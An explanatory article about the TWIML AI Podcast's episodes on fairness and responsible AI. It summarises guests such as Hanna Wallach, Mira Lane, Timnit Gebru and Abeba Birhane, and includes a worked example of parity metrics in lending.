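# The TWIML AI Podcast's episodes on AI ethics, fairness and responsible AI

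## The podcast and how it took up fairness

The TWIML AI Podcast, formerly This Week in Machine Learning & AI, is an interview show about machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Sam Charrington, an industry analyst, founded and hosts the show. He released the first episode on 21 May 2016, and StationLM's podcast directory entry *Sam Charrington* lists episode 773 for 12 August 2026. Most episodes are about methods and products, but some are about whether machine learning systems treat people fairly and what their developers should do when the systems don't.

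TWIML, the company that grew up around the show, aims it at researchers, data scientists, engineers and business leaders who are comfortable with technology. Many listeners are practitioners, people who build, deploy or manage machine learning systems at work. About three years after the launch, TWIML counted over seven million downloads. A later, undated profile, TWIML's *Sam Charrington*, puts the figure at nearly ten million and says Charrington has interviewed more than 400 people. He also sells advice to companies through TWIML, which helps them plan their use of AI. VentureBeat's *Sam Charrington, This Week In Machine Learning & AI* names him as founder of CloudPulse Strategies, which helps technology marketers and executives win credibility with data scientists. He therefore approaches fairness as someone who works in the industry, and companies have sponsored some of the episodes.

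An episode usually has one guest and runs for forty minutes to an hour. Charrington tends to begin with the guest's earlier work and then move to a recent paper or project. His conversation with the computer scientist Alvin Grissom II is typical. TWIML's *Pathologies of Neural Models and Interpretability with Alvin Grissom II* (2019) describes a short opening chat about predicting verbs, then a long discussion of one paper on why trained models can be overconfident. Each episode has a web page with show notes, which include a summary and often a list of links.

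### How bias gets into a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train one, an engineer gathers examples whose right answers are already recorded, such as old loan applications and whether the bank approved them. A training procedure runs each application through the model, compares the output with the recorded answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can produce an answer for an application that nobody has decided yet.

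That procedure doesn't check whether the recorded answers were fair. If loan officers used to turn down good applicants from one part of town, even without meaning any harm, the records hold those refusals as correct answers, and a model that matches the records well will keep rejecting applicants like them. TWIML's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach* (2019), the notes to an interview with a Microsoft researcher, describes the same problem of inadvertent human biases tainting data. Its reading list includes a news story about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it showed bias against women.

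Bias can also arise when a group is missing from the training data or rare in it. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, so a model can do badly on a group with few examples and still score well overall. However much data there is, someone still has to choose what the model predicts and which mistakes count as serious.

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats people that put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. The word "unjustified" matters because any model that sorts people treats them differently, and much of the disagreement among the show's guests is about who decides which differences are acceptable. Responsible AI is the practice, usually inside organisations, of finding and reducing the harms that AI systems may cause.

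*Responsible AI*, the page that collects TWIML's episodes on the subject, states the problem more ambitiously, speaking of making systems "free of the bias and inherent issues of humanity". This is hard to reconcile with how another podcast billed Charrington's guest appearance in February 2020. The Cloudcast (2020) promised a discussion of "the inherent bias built into every AI & ML model". If every model has some bias built in, a team can look for it and reduce it but can't expect to remove it all.

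### The Black in AI series, 2018 to 2020

In December 2017 Charrington went to NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large annual machine learning conference, and attended the first workshop of Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers and practitioners in the field. He found guests there for a series, TWIML's *Black in AI 2018* (2018). In his introduction to the series, he recalled the talks, the student posters and the dinner afterwards, and praised the group for supporting "a diverse pool of AI students and practitioners". One of the organisers, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had been on the show a few months before.

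The workshop aimed to increase the presence of Black people in AI "for both diversity and data bias prevention purposes", according to the announcement carried by Microsoft (2017). The organisers asked for two-page abstracts on any theoretical, empirical or applied topic, not only bias, and promised each one at least two reviewers. The presenter had to be a Black researcher, though not necessarily the first author. The organisers did not explain there how greater presence would prevent bias, but presumably they thought that people whom a flawed dataset would hurt are more likely to notice the flaw.

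Charrington's series opened on 5 February 2018 with another of the organisers, Moustapha Cissé, then at Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris. Cissé worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. TWIML's *Security and Safety in AI* (2018) records that the talk then turned to bias in datasets, and to Cissé's hope for models that could detect it and adjust their own training to avoid absorbing it. That hope depends on bias being a technical fault that a better training procedure could remove, which several later guests disputed.

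The roboticist Ayanna Howard followed on 13 February, in episode 110. Charrington (2018), in *Trust in Human-Robot/AI Interactions with Ayanna Howard*, wrote that she had described her work on robots for children and several experiments on trust, including a simulated emergency whose result he chose not to give away. The description fits *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016), a study Howard published with four co-authors. Participants watched a robot do an ordinary task and then decided whether to follow it in what looked like a fire.

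Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to each follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher was steering it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door shut, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

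According to Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, all the participants followed the robot's directions, however badly it had performed earlier. They began to doubt it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers guessed that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. According to the paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), designers must ensure that such robots either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning".

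Although none of this concerns race or gender, it does bear on a common remedy for biased systems, leaving the final decision to a person. If a loan officer defers to a score as readily as those students deferred to the robot, the officer's review will correct very little. One mock fire with a few dozen students can't show that loan officers do. But Howard has also raised the concern outside robotics. In Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020), she called overtrust troubling in healthcare, where human judgment should sometimes have priority.

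Much of the rest of the 2018 series had no such connection to fairness. *Data Science for Poaching Prevention and Disease Treatment with Nyalleng Moorosi* (Charrington, 2018) introduced a South African researcher who was trying to predict rhino poaching in Kruger National Park with sparse data. *Classical Machine Learning for Infant Medical Diagnosis with Charles Onu* (TWIML, 2018) covered Onu's start-up, whose model detects oxygen deprivation in newborns from the sounds they make. The last guest, Zenna Tavares, studied how to run programs backwards, from output to input. Charrington had met him at a different conference (TWIML, *Inverse Programming for Deeper AI with Zenna Tavares*, 2018).

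The second series, a year later, was similar. It began on 31 January 2019 with episode 225, in which Randi Williams, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, talked about PopBots, a curriculum that teaches preschool children three basic concepts of artificial intelligence. TWIML's *Teaching AI to Preschoolers with Randi Williams* (2019) lists the curriculum's origins and her goals for it among the topics. The series ended with Sicelukwanda Zwane, a master's student in Johannesburg. As TWIML's *Safer Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Action Priors with Sicelukwanda Zwane* (2019) explains, his paper is about reusing what a robot has learned on one task so that it needs less trial and error on the next. It is not about ethics, despite the word "safer" in its title. The 2020 series opened with farming data and food security, in TWIML's *AI for Agriculture and Global Food Security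 with Nemo Semret* (2020). Abeba Birhane, whose paper on algorithmic injustice had won the workshop's best paper award, followed three days later.

The series therefore broadened the show's range of guests at least as much as its range of topics. No interview in the series was evidence for or against the workshop's idea that a more diverse field produces less biased systems, but the guests' work, such as detecting birth asphyxia from a baby's cry, was reason enough to interview them. TWIML did something similar in late 2018 with speakers from the Deep Learning Indaba, a meeting in South Africa that aims to expand African participation in the field.

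Technical work could still lead back to fairness. Sanmi Koyejo, another organiser of the 2017 workshop, came on a few episodes after Birhane to discuss how to choose the measure used to judge a model. His method relies on people who understand the consequences of errors. A doctor, for instance, knows how a missed disease compares with a needless treatment but may not be able to put a number on it. The researcher shows the doctor pairs of classifiers, asks which is better each time, and works out from the answers how the doctor weighs the two mistakes. TWIML's *Metric Elicitation and Robust Distributed Learning with Sanmi Koyejo* compares this to an eye exam. Koyejo said that different measures of fairness also reflect different trade-offs, and he was planning to use the same kind of questioning to find the right one for a given setting. That would give a team a principled way to choose, although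 the result would depend heavily on whom the team asked.

### The playlist and the film panel of 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. About a week later Charrington released an unnumbered episode, "On George Floyd, Empathy, and the Road Ahead". In the written version TWIML published, he spoke "as a Black man" of his anger and of his frustration at "having been here before and knowing that I'll be here again". He asked listeners to begin with empathy and to examine their own prejudices. He also asked people in AI to support organisations that work for the fair use of the technology and for a broad range of people to help build it, including AI Now, AI4ALL, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives.

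The following week, Charrington drew on the show's back catalogue for a playlist of eight episodes, *Ethics, Bias, and Fairness in AI*. He explained that everyone has a duty to fight racism, but the machine learning community has a "unique responsibility" to see that its products don't reinforce racial and socioeconomic biases. He hoped listeners would use the episodes to start conversations with colleagues and friends.

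Four of the eight question whether technical work is enough. Ben Green argued that computer scientists who want to do "social good" often lack a rigorous political or social account of what good is. Sharad Goel, whose Stanford Open Policing Project gathers and analyses policing data, explained why mathematical definitions can't settle whether an algorithm is biased. Karen Levy discussed surveillance and how it harms marginalised groups. Birhane wanted ethics to start from the communities that technology puts at risk.

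Three of the others deal more directly with practitioners' daily work: Wallach on fairness in machine learning, Sarah Bird of Microsoft on bringing research responsibly into products, and a panel from TWIML's own conference on methods that teams had found useful. The remaining episode is Gebru's survey of trends in the field. Across the eight episodes, Goel warned against relying on formal definitions, while engineers recommended tools. These positions are compatible, since a measurement can be useful without settling whether a system is fair, but listeners had to work that out for themselves.

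None of the 2018 Black in AI interviews made the list, not even those with Cissé and Howard. TWIML celebrated its Black guests' work in industry and academia, whatever the subject, in a separate playlist, *#AmplifyBlackSTEM*. It also arranged a group viewing of a new interview with Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, with her and Charrington taking questions in the chat. Later that summer, Deb Raji came on the podcast to discuss how outside auditors were changing the facial recognition business.

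Raji returned in the autumn for a panel on *Coded Bias*, a documentary about Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab. The Anti-Eugenics Project's *Coded Bias* describes the film as the story of her discovery that facial recognition is inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, and of her campaign for a law against biased algorithms. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2026), Buolamwini recalled that the film-maker first proposed a documentary "maybe about racist robots", and that she told the film-maker to work on the name. After premiering at Sundance, the film reached Netflix in 2021, so TWIML's audience saw it before most people could.

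The panel followed a screening at TWIMLfest, TWIML's 2020 event, and Charrington released the recording on 27 November as episode 431. The panellists were Raji, then at Mozilla; Shalini Kantayya, the film's director; and Meredith Broussard of New York University, who also contributed to the film. They discussed systems with disparate impact, meaning systems that burden some groups more than others, whatever their makers intended. According to Charrington's *An Exploration of Coded Bias*, they also talked about how to reduce that disparity and how listeners could get involved. His description mentions the "oppressive and dehumanizing impact" of biased systems, while TWIML's earlier announcement, *Coded Bias* (2020), has "sometimes" before the same phrase. The wording in both is TWIML's, so it doesn't show how strongly any one panellist put the point.

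The episode's web page is even less helpful, evidently because someone pasted in the text for another panel. Halfway through a sentence about this panel, TWIML's *An Exploration of Coded Bias* (2020) switches to feature stores, which are databases that supply models with their inputs, and to getting products to market faster.

These slips matter because show notes are often the only written record of a conversation. TWIML's site has full transcripts of the interviews with Wallach, with Bird in 2019, and with Mira Lane, who directed ethics and society work at Microsoft. Most of the other fairness episodes have only notes, which range from a few sentences to a short article with quotations, as for Birhane and Koyejo. The notes are good evidence of which topics came up, but they seldom include the steps of a guest's argument or what Charrington asked when he was unconvinced. Readers have to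 go to the recording or the guest's own papers for the reasoning.

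## What Hanna Wallach and other industry guests told practitioners

Charrington released his interview with Hanna Wallach on 20 February 2019 as episode 232, part of a series Microsoft paid for. According to TWIML's transcript, Wallach, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, started out building models that find topics in large collections of documents. She came to care more about the people writing the documents, worked for years with political scientists, and turned to fairness about four years before the interview.

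Charrington kept asking what practitioners could do. Wallach's answer was mostly about ordinary choices, such as what to build and which data to use, and only a little about algorithms.

### Four kinds of harm

Wallach sorted unfair systems by the harm they do, drawing on work with Aaron Shapiro, Solon Barocas and Kate Crawford. In the best-known cases, a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. One is COMPAS, which courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend when deciding whom to release on bail. Another is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool.

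A system can also work worse for some people than for others. Wallach, who is British and has a lisp, said that about five years earlier, speech recognition had often failed to recognize her words. She also cited *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's test of commercial software that classifies faces by gender.

Her main example of stereotyping was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of the ads shown in web searches for people's names. Black-sounding names brought up ads suggesting a criminal past more often than white-sounding names did. Wallach found the same kind of harm in word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space according to the words that usually surround it. In the embeddings that researchers tested, "man" lay closer to "programmer" and "woman" closer to "homemaker".

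The remaining kind is over- or under-representation. Matthew Kay and colleagues at the University of Washington compared the shares of men and women in image search results for various occupations with the actual shares in those jobs. For occupations with at least as many men as women, the results exaggerated the share of men.

These distinctions help a team choose a remedy. More recordings of people with lisps may well fix a speech recogniser. But an embedding that puts "woman" near "homemaker" may accurately reflect how people write, in which case more text of the same sort won't help.

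### Decisions at every stage

Charrington suggested that the trouble always traces back to biased data. Wallach agreed that much of it comes from data, but she thought blaming data or algorithms hid the real source, "people's decisions at every point in that machine learning life cycle".

The first decision is what the system is for. Wallach advised teams to ask who would lose power because of it and who would gain power. Sometimes, she said, the right conclusion is that "we should not be building that technology". She gave no example of such a system and didn't discuss who inside a company could insist on stopping one.

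Next, a team has to find something measurable to stand in for what it cares about. Developers of predictive policing systems, for example, may use past arrests as a proxy for crime. If police have patrolled a poor neighbourhood more heavily, they will have made more arrests there, and the model will forecast more crime there. A force that acts on the forecast will then send more officers there and record still more arrests.

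Wallach described a similar problem in systems that rate teachers by their students' test scores, though a good teacher does more than prepare students for tests. Her third case was image search. She said many search engines returned pictures of children for "boy" but pictures of grown women for "girl", probably because the companies tuned their engines to attract clicks. This problem is hard to correct because people who search for "girl" don't all want the same thing.

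In each of these cases, the model might predict its target very well. The fault is in the choice of target, so a standard accuracy test would not detect it.

The next step is choosing data, and Wallach warned against using a dataset just because it already exists. A team should check that the data matches the setting where the system will run and includes enough people from every group the system will affect. In 2011 Boston released Street Bump, an app that used the movement of iPhones in cars to detect potholes. At the time, iPhone owners were mostly affluent and lived in certain neighbourhoods, so the app was a poor guide to where the city's potholes were, as Boston soon realised. When a team chooses a model, it should write down the model's assumptions and question each one.

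Wallach wanted social scientists, lawyers, policymakers and the people a system would affect to take part, because she didn't think computer scientists could do the work alone. She pointed to the University of Washington's Diverse Voices project, whose guide explains how to get comments from affected people on technology policy documents. She thought teams could adapt the guide for use when defining a new system.

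### Parity metrics and a loan example

Wallach's most technical suggestion was to change what a model learns to do. Besides training a loan model to reduce its errors, engineers can give it a second goal by using a parity metric, a number that compares a model's results across groups, such as the gap in approval rates. In its simplest form, the training procedure then minimises

error rate + λ × gap

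where λ (lambda) is a weight that the team chooses. At zero, the procedure ignores the gap, and a high enough value makes it close the gap at almost any cost in errors. Wallach and her Microsoft colleagues had published free code that applies the general idea to many kinds of model and metric.

An example (the author's own, not Wallach's) shows how closing the gap can make decisions less accurate. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. A perfect model approves exactly those people. The bank then decides to approve equal numbers from each group.

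| Approved in A and B | Gap in approval rates | Would repay, but refused | Approved, but won't repay | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 20 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 and 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With 50 approvals in each group, the bank turns away ten people in group A who would have repaid and lends to ten in group B who won't repay. The perfect model scores 0.2λ in the formula and the equalised one scores 0.1, so training favours equal approvals when λ is above 0.5. The mathematics doesn't determine what λ should be. The metric also doesn't distinguish between the last three rows, although a refused applicant and a borrower in default would see a large difference.

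If the bank instead compares the share of good applicants it approves in each group, the perfect model scores 100 per cent in both, so there is no gap. Wallach recommended a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on these trade-offs and on why a team can't pick one definition, optimise for it "and call it quits".

The example also assumes that the bank knows who would repay. Real banks estimate this from past loans, and they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the records understate how likely group B is to repay, making approval rates more equal could remove errors instead of adding them.

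Wallach objected to the usual name, "fairness metrics". They are "really parity metrics", she said, and leave out other parts of fairness, such as justice and due process. She didn't elaborate, but a bank, for example, could get a perfect score by approving 50 people from each group and still refuse to give anyone a reason or hear an appeal. The score also can't show why fewer people in group B are able to repay.

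Sharad Goel, then at Stanford, made a more formal case against relying on such definitions. TWIML's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness with Sharad Goel* (2020), the notes to episode 363, names the paper that he came to discuss. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, examined three definitions and found serious statistical limitations in all of them:

- Anti-classification means that decisions don't explicitly use sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, or proxies for them. This can harm the people it should protect. If women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal record, a score that ignores gender will overstate the risk that women pose.
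- Classification parity means that common measures of a model's performance, such as its rate of false alarms, are equal across groups. Enforcing it can also backfire, much as the bank's equal approvals left ten more people in group B with debts they couldn't pay.
- Calibration means that people with the same risk score turn out the same way equally often, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel thought this generally desirable but little guarantee of fair decisions. A lender could score people by neighbourhood alone, stay calibrated, and refuse many good applicants who live in the wrong place.

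Their alternative was to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike, as the perfect loan model does. They added that this isn't always appropriate, and that a team must define and measure its target carefully to avoid entrenching biases in the data, which is also Wallach's point about arrests and crime.

Goel returned in August 2022 to discuss definitions of fairness based on cause and effect (TWIML, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences with Sharad Goel*, 2022). In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a later version of the earlier paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) reached the stronger conclusion that enforcing formal definitions typically produces "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, which roughly means that some other available policy would serve all the competing goals better.

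These are strong objections to forcing a gap to zero, but much weaker objections to measuring it. A bank that finds a gap of 20 points has a good reason to look for a bad proxy or missing data, even if it decides to leave the gap alone.

### What product teams were missing

While designing an interface for their code, Wallach and her colleagues talked to product groups at Microsoft and other companies. They learned that the yes-or-no decisions fairness researchers had studied intensively, such as whether to approve a loan or hire someone, were less common in industry than they had thought. So they set out to ask practitioners what they needed.

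*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 35 people on 25 teams at 10 companies and a survey of another 267 practitioners. Wallach, one of the five authors, gave the same figures on the podcast. In the main round of interviews, the researchers asked people to recall a time when they had found a fairness problem, then to imagine that an oracle could have answered any question at that moment. Wallach described three mismatches between what practitioners needed and what academics were producing.

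Many teams built chatbots, tutoring software or search engines, where a single number captures little of what can go wrong. A manager at a search company recalled that an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men. When the team tried out remedies, many users objected to the company "manipulating" the results. Only 23 per cent of respondents asked whether their team had fairness metrics said this was very or extremely accurate, although only about a quarter of the sample got the question.

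Another mismatch was that most methods for auditing a system require the auditor to know each person's race or gender, and many teams didn't. Some had figures for a whole region or school, but these can be misleading. An employee of a tutoring company pointed out that a school's overall make-up may not match that of the product's users if only its gifted students use it. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, found it buggy, and decided not to use it.

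Charrington said, as he had on earlier episodes, that regulators forbid using race or gender in decisions in many of the areas where a team would most want to correct for them. Wallach agreed that this created a "really difficult tension" between good machine learning practice and the law, and said she was writing a paper on it with a Stanford law student. Charrington wondered whether something like differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out any one person's data, could help. Wallach mentioned a proposal to encrypt sensitive attributes so that only auditors could use them, which she found promising but hard to put into practice. Some of the interviewees had been warier, and told the researchers that much of the difficulty would be persuading policymakers and others that such a scheme was secure.

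US lenders still generally may not ask about or consider an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as self-tests and required monitoring, according to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024). In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover lending policies that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects (summarised in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit to overturn the change.

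The last mismatch was over whether to fix the data or the model. Academics usually take a standard dataset as given and try to correct the model, whereas practitioners often have more control over the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 per cent had collected more data, the most common remedy. But one developer of image-captioning software called it a last resort because of the cost, and another couldn't add pictures of Taiwanese celebrities because nobody on the team knew what they looked like. Teams sometimes changed neither the data nor the model. When one captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

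Wallach said less on air about how little support these practitioners had. Only 21 per cent of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36 per cent said it gave none. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time, and many learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

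Holstein and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had already received bad publicity. They acknowledged that their interviewees were probably unusually motivated, so the study is good evidence of what hinders people who want to improve fairness, but weaker evidence of how common each problem is across the industry.

### Organising the work

Mira Lane, whose interview Charrington released two days after Wallach's, ran a team at Microsoft that tried to make such work routine. She had taken a design job in the company's AI group only on the condition that it included work on ethics. According to the transcript of TWIML's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, people who presented a technology at her group's all-hands meetings also had to show its "dark side", so that discussing what could go wrong became normal. The team also made a kind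 of game in which players imagine a particular user's one-star review. For example, a woman using voice recognition in her car might complain that she had to yell and it still didn't recognise her.

Lane's researchers also worked with product teams, including one designing a device that identifies the people in a meeting and transcribes what they say. Interviews confirmed earlier findings that monitoring a room changes people's behaviour, and that it affects women, minorities and junior staff more than others. Lane's team took this to the designers and discussed how to put privacy first and let people opt in. Charrington admitted that his first idea had been to hide the device so that nobody would act differently, and that this was "exactly wrong".

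He pressed Lane on datasheets, documents that describe how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Several companies had published proposals for such documents, he said, but none had yet released them for its own services. She replied that Microsoft was preparing something similar for facial recognition. Internally, her group was starting with a minimal version because the full specification was long and the group first had to examine how it collected data.

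Charrington also asked where in a company this work belongs. Lane wanted a corporate board to set principles and teams within engineering to try them out and report back. A board alone risked producing "PR speak", and engineers alone might drift from the company's principles. The arrangement depends on a company continuing to fund the teams within engineering, and Microsoft and others later cut theirs.

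A panel at TWIML's own conference that autumn discussed the same practical questions. The panellists were Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco, Guillaume Saint-Jacques of LinkedIn and Parinaz Sobhani of the investment firm Georgian Partners. According to TWIML (2019), their main concerns included paying more attention to harm than to algorithmic bias and giving people specific responsibility for systems. A system can treat every group alike and still hurt all of them, so looking for harm can reveal problems that looking for bias would miss. The panel also recommended preventive guardrails, because no system will ever be perfect.

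In episode 381 (June 2020), Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture discussed how to build teams and processes for governing AI. TWIML's *2020* (2020) lists the questions she explored but not her answers. One was whether governance has to be authoritarian, which is a difficult question for a company like Lane's. A board that can't stop a product can't act on Wallach's advice that some systems shouldn't exist, but engineers may hide problems from a board they fear.

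### Microsoft's sponsorship

Microsoft employed Wallach and Lane and paid for their episodes. Langston described the series as sponsored by Microsoft in *Podcast series explores how AI can help solve society's toughest challenges*, a post on Microsoft's news site, and all six episodes featured Microsoft employees. TWIML's *AI for the Benefit of Society with Microsoft* described the series' purpose as looking at "how Microsoft is helping people solve some of society's greatest challenges". Microsoft sold AI products and stood to gain if listeners concluded that it built them responsibly. Charrington had a commercial reason not to embarrass Microsoft, and his guests had a similar reason because they worked there.

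He opened both episodes by thanking Microsoft for its sponsorship. Before the guest spoke, he also gave listeners the company's view of itself as "committed to ensuring the responsible development and use of AI".

Wallach's advice doesn't read like marketing, because she told listeners to consider not building some systems and explained the limits of the metrics that her own code was designed to enforce. She urged them to read nearly everything from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and mentioned that one of its founders also worked at Microsoft Research. She based her account of what practitioners lack on a paper that anyone can check.

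The sponsorship may have had more effect on what went unsaid. The failure Wallach described was Amazon's. When she brought up *Gender Shades*, she didn't mention that it had tested Microsoft's software among other products, and Charrington didn't ask. Lane was franker in one respect, saying that "most of our systems are not tuned to be diverse". Charrington was also tougher with her. He complained of technology vendors who say they only make the guns and don't shoot them, and asked whether executives worried about the bottom line. Lane said she heard little pushback of that kind at Microsoft. Charrington didn't ask either guest to name a product the company had decided not to build.

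## Timnit Gebru, Abeba Birhane and the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru gave Charrington three interviews between December 2017 and April 2022. At the time of the first, she was a colleague of Wallach's at Microsoft Research in New York. By the second, she had moved to Google. By the third, she had left Google in a dispute over a paper and was running her own institute. Over the three interviews, her subject shifted from what a model can learn about people to who controls the research.

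### Estimating demographics from cars

According to TWIML's notes to episode 88, *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate Demographics*, Charrington met Gebru at the NIPS conference and asked mainly about a study she had just released. In that study, *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) used the cars on the street to try to estimate figures that the US Census Bureau collects in its American Community Survey. The Bureau spends about $250 million a year on the survey, but the figures for smaller places can be years out of date.

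The team collected 50 million Street View images of 200 American cities. One program found 22 million cars in them, and a neural network sorted each car into one of 2,657 types by make, model, body and age. For every city, zip code or voting precinct, the researchers summarized the cars in 88 numbers, such as their average price and the share of Hondas. They fitted simple statistical models linking those numbers to census figures and votes in counties whose names begin with A, B or C, then used the models to make predictions for the other counties.

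Across the 165 test cities, the estimates correlated with the survey figures at 0.82 for median household income, where 1 would be a perfect match, 0.87 for the share of Asian residents, 0.81 for Black residents and 0.54 for people without a high school degree. If a city had more sedans than pickup trucks, there was an 88 per cent chance that it had voted Democratic. The network identified the exact type of car only a third of the time, but it was much better at broad features, such as whether the car was made in America. Many errors presumably cancelled out over thousands of cars.

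Some of the voting results are less impressive than they sound. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, but guessing "Republican" for every precinct would have scored just as well, because only two were Democratic.

One difficulty was finding labelled photos to train on. Experts had to label Street View cars by hand, which is expensive, whereas car-sales websites are full of photos that sellers have already labelled. But sales photos are large and clear, while cars in Street View are small, blurry and often half hidden. Gebru, Hoffman and Li (2017), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, measured the effect of this difference on 170 types of car. A network trained on sales photos identified 73.9 per cent of the cars in other sales photos but only 8.5 per cent of those in Street View.

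Domain adaptation means making a model work on data unlike its training data. For the demographic study, the team shrank the sales photos to match Street View and used each Street View photo ten times in training. In the second paper, Gebru and colleagues also trained the network to recognise features such as make and body type, and penalised it when those answers contradicted the car it had identified. Together with an existing adaptation method, this raised accuracy on Street View photos from 9 to 19 per cent, which is still poor.

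Gebru explained on the show how domain adaptation relates to fairness, though TWIML doesn't record the explanation. The likely link is that a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people will be unreliable on darker faces, much as the car network was on Street View images, because it wasn't trained to classify that kind of image. Testing it on more photos from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. Adaptation can help, but only after someone notices which people the training data left out.

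The demographic study also raised an ethical problem. Its authors wrote that nobody should use public data to violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Gebru later saw follow-up research that used a similar method to work out what insurance people should have. "And that is very scary to me," she said in Women in Data Science's *Advocating for Diversity, Inclusion and Ethics in AI*, adding that she wished researchers could attach an addendum to old papers explaining how they meant others to use them. The study's estimates describe areas, so an insurer who used them to price one customer's policy would be basing the price on her neighbours' cars.

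### Gender Shades, model cards and datasheets

In episode 336, released in January 2020, Gebru reviewed the previous year's research on fairness. The reading list in TWIML's *AI Rewind 2019* (2020) includes both practical tools and warnings about relying on them.

Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They collected 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by skin type and gender, and ran them through gender-classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. IBM's product misclassified 12 per cent of all the faces, including 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product, the most accurate of the three, misclassified none of the lighter-skinned men and 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

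Testing only by skin colour or only by gender would have shown smaller gaps, because the errors were concentrated among dark-skinned women. The photos were mostly good official portraits, so the software may well do worse on ordinary pictures.

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven co-authors proposed model cards in 2019 to show such results to anyone considering using a model. Each card is a short document that gives the model's intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its accuracy for each relevant group and combination of groups. IBM's card would have included the 34.7 per cent figure. Gebru also proposed datasheets, with Wallach and others. A datasheet, which Charrington had discussed with Mira Lane, describes the data in a similar way, so a buyer could see beforehand that most of the faces in a training set were pale. The reading list also includes a version for text, the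 data statement, which records who wrote or spoke the words in a dataset. The linguist Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed it. All three proposals were still on the reading list when Gebru appeared years later on another podcast, Reimagining the Internet.

This advice is useful to practitioners because a small team can write a model card without waiting for a law or a new algorithm. But the company writes its own card and chooses which groups to report on, and the card doesn't require anyone to fix the gap it reveals.

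Other papers on the list are more sceptical of technical repairs. *Lipstick on a Pig* tested methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings and found that they mostly hid it. Stereotypically female jobs still clustered together afterwards, so another program could recover the bias. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* objects to treating race as a fixed attribute in a dataset, because societies create and change racial categories.

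### Birhane's relational ethics

A team could use *Gender Shades* to make a gender classifier equally accurate for everyone without asking whether software should guess people's gender. Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student at University College Dublin, wanted to ask such questions first. Her interview came five weeks after Gebru's second. Her background was in embodied cognitive science, which studies thinking as something people do with their bodies and in a particular society, not only as computation in the brain.

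Birhane began with how predictions affect the people they describe. A model that predicts who will commit a crime, succeed in a job or repay a loan puts people into categories, and TWIML's *Algorithmic Injustices* (2020) calls the result the "harm of categorization". Disadvantaged people suffer more of this harm. Being wrongly refused a loan, for instance, can be much more damaging for someone without savings.

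*Algorithmic Injustices* (Birhane and Cummins, 2019), the paper behind the interview, explains why better accuracy doesn't remove the problem. To build a hiring system, a team has to reduce a disputed word such as "successful" to something a computer can count. Once employers use the system, that measure determines who gets hired and applicants learn to fit it, so the model helps create the pattern it was supposed to detect.

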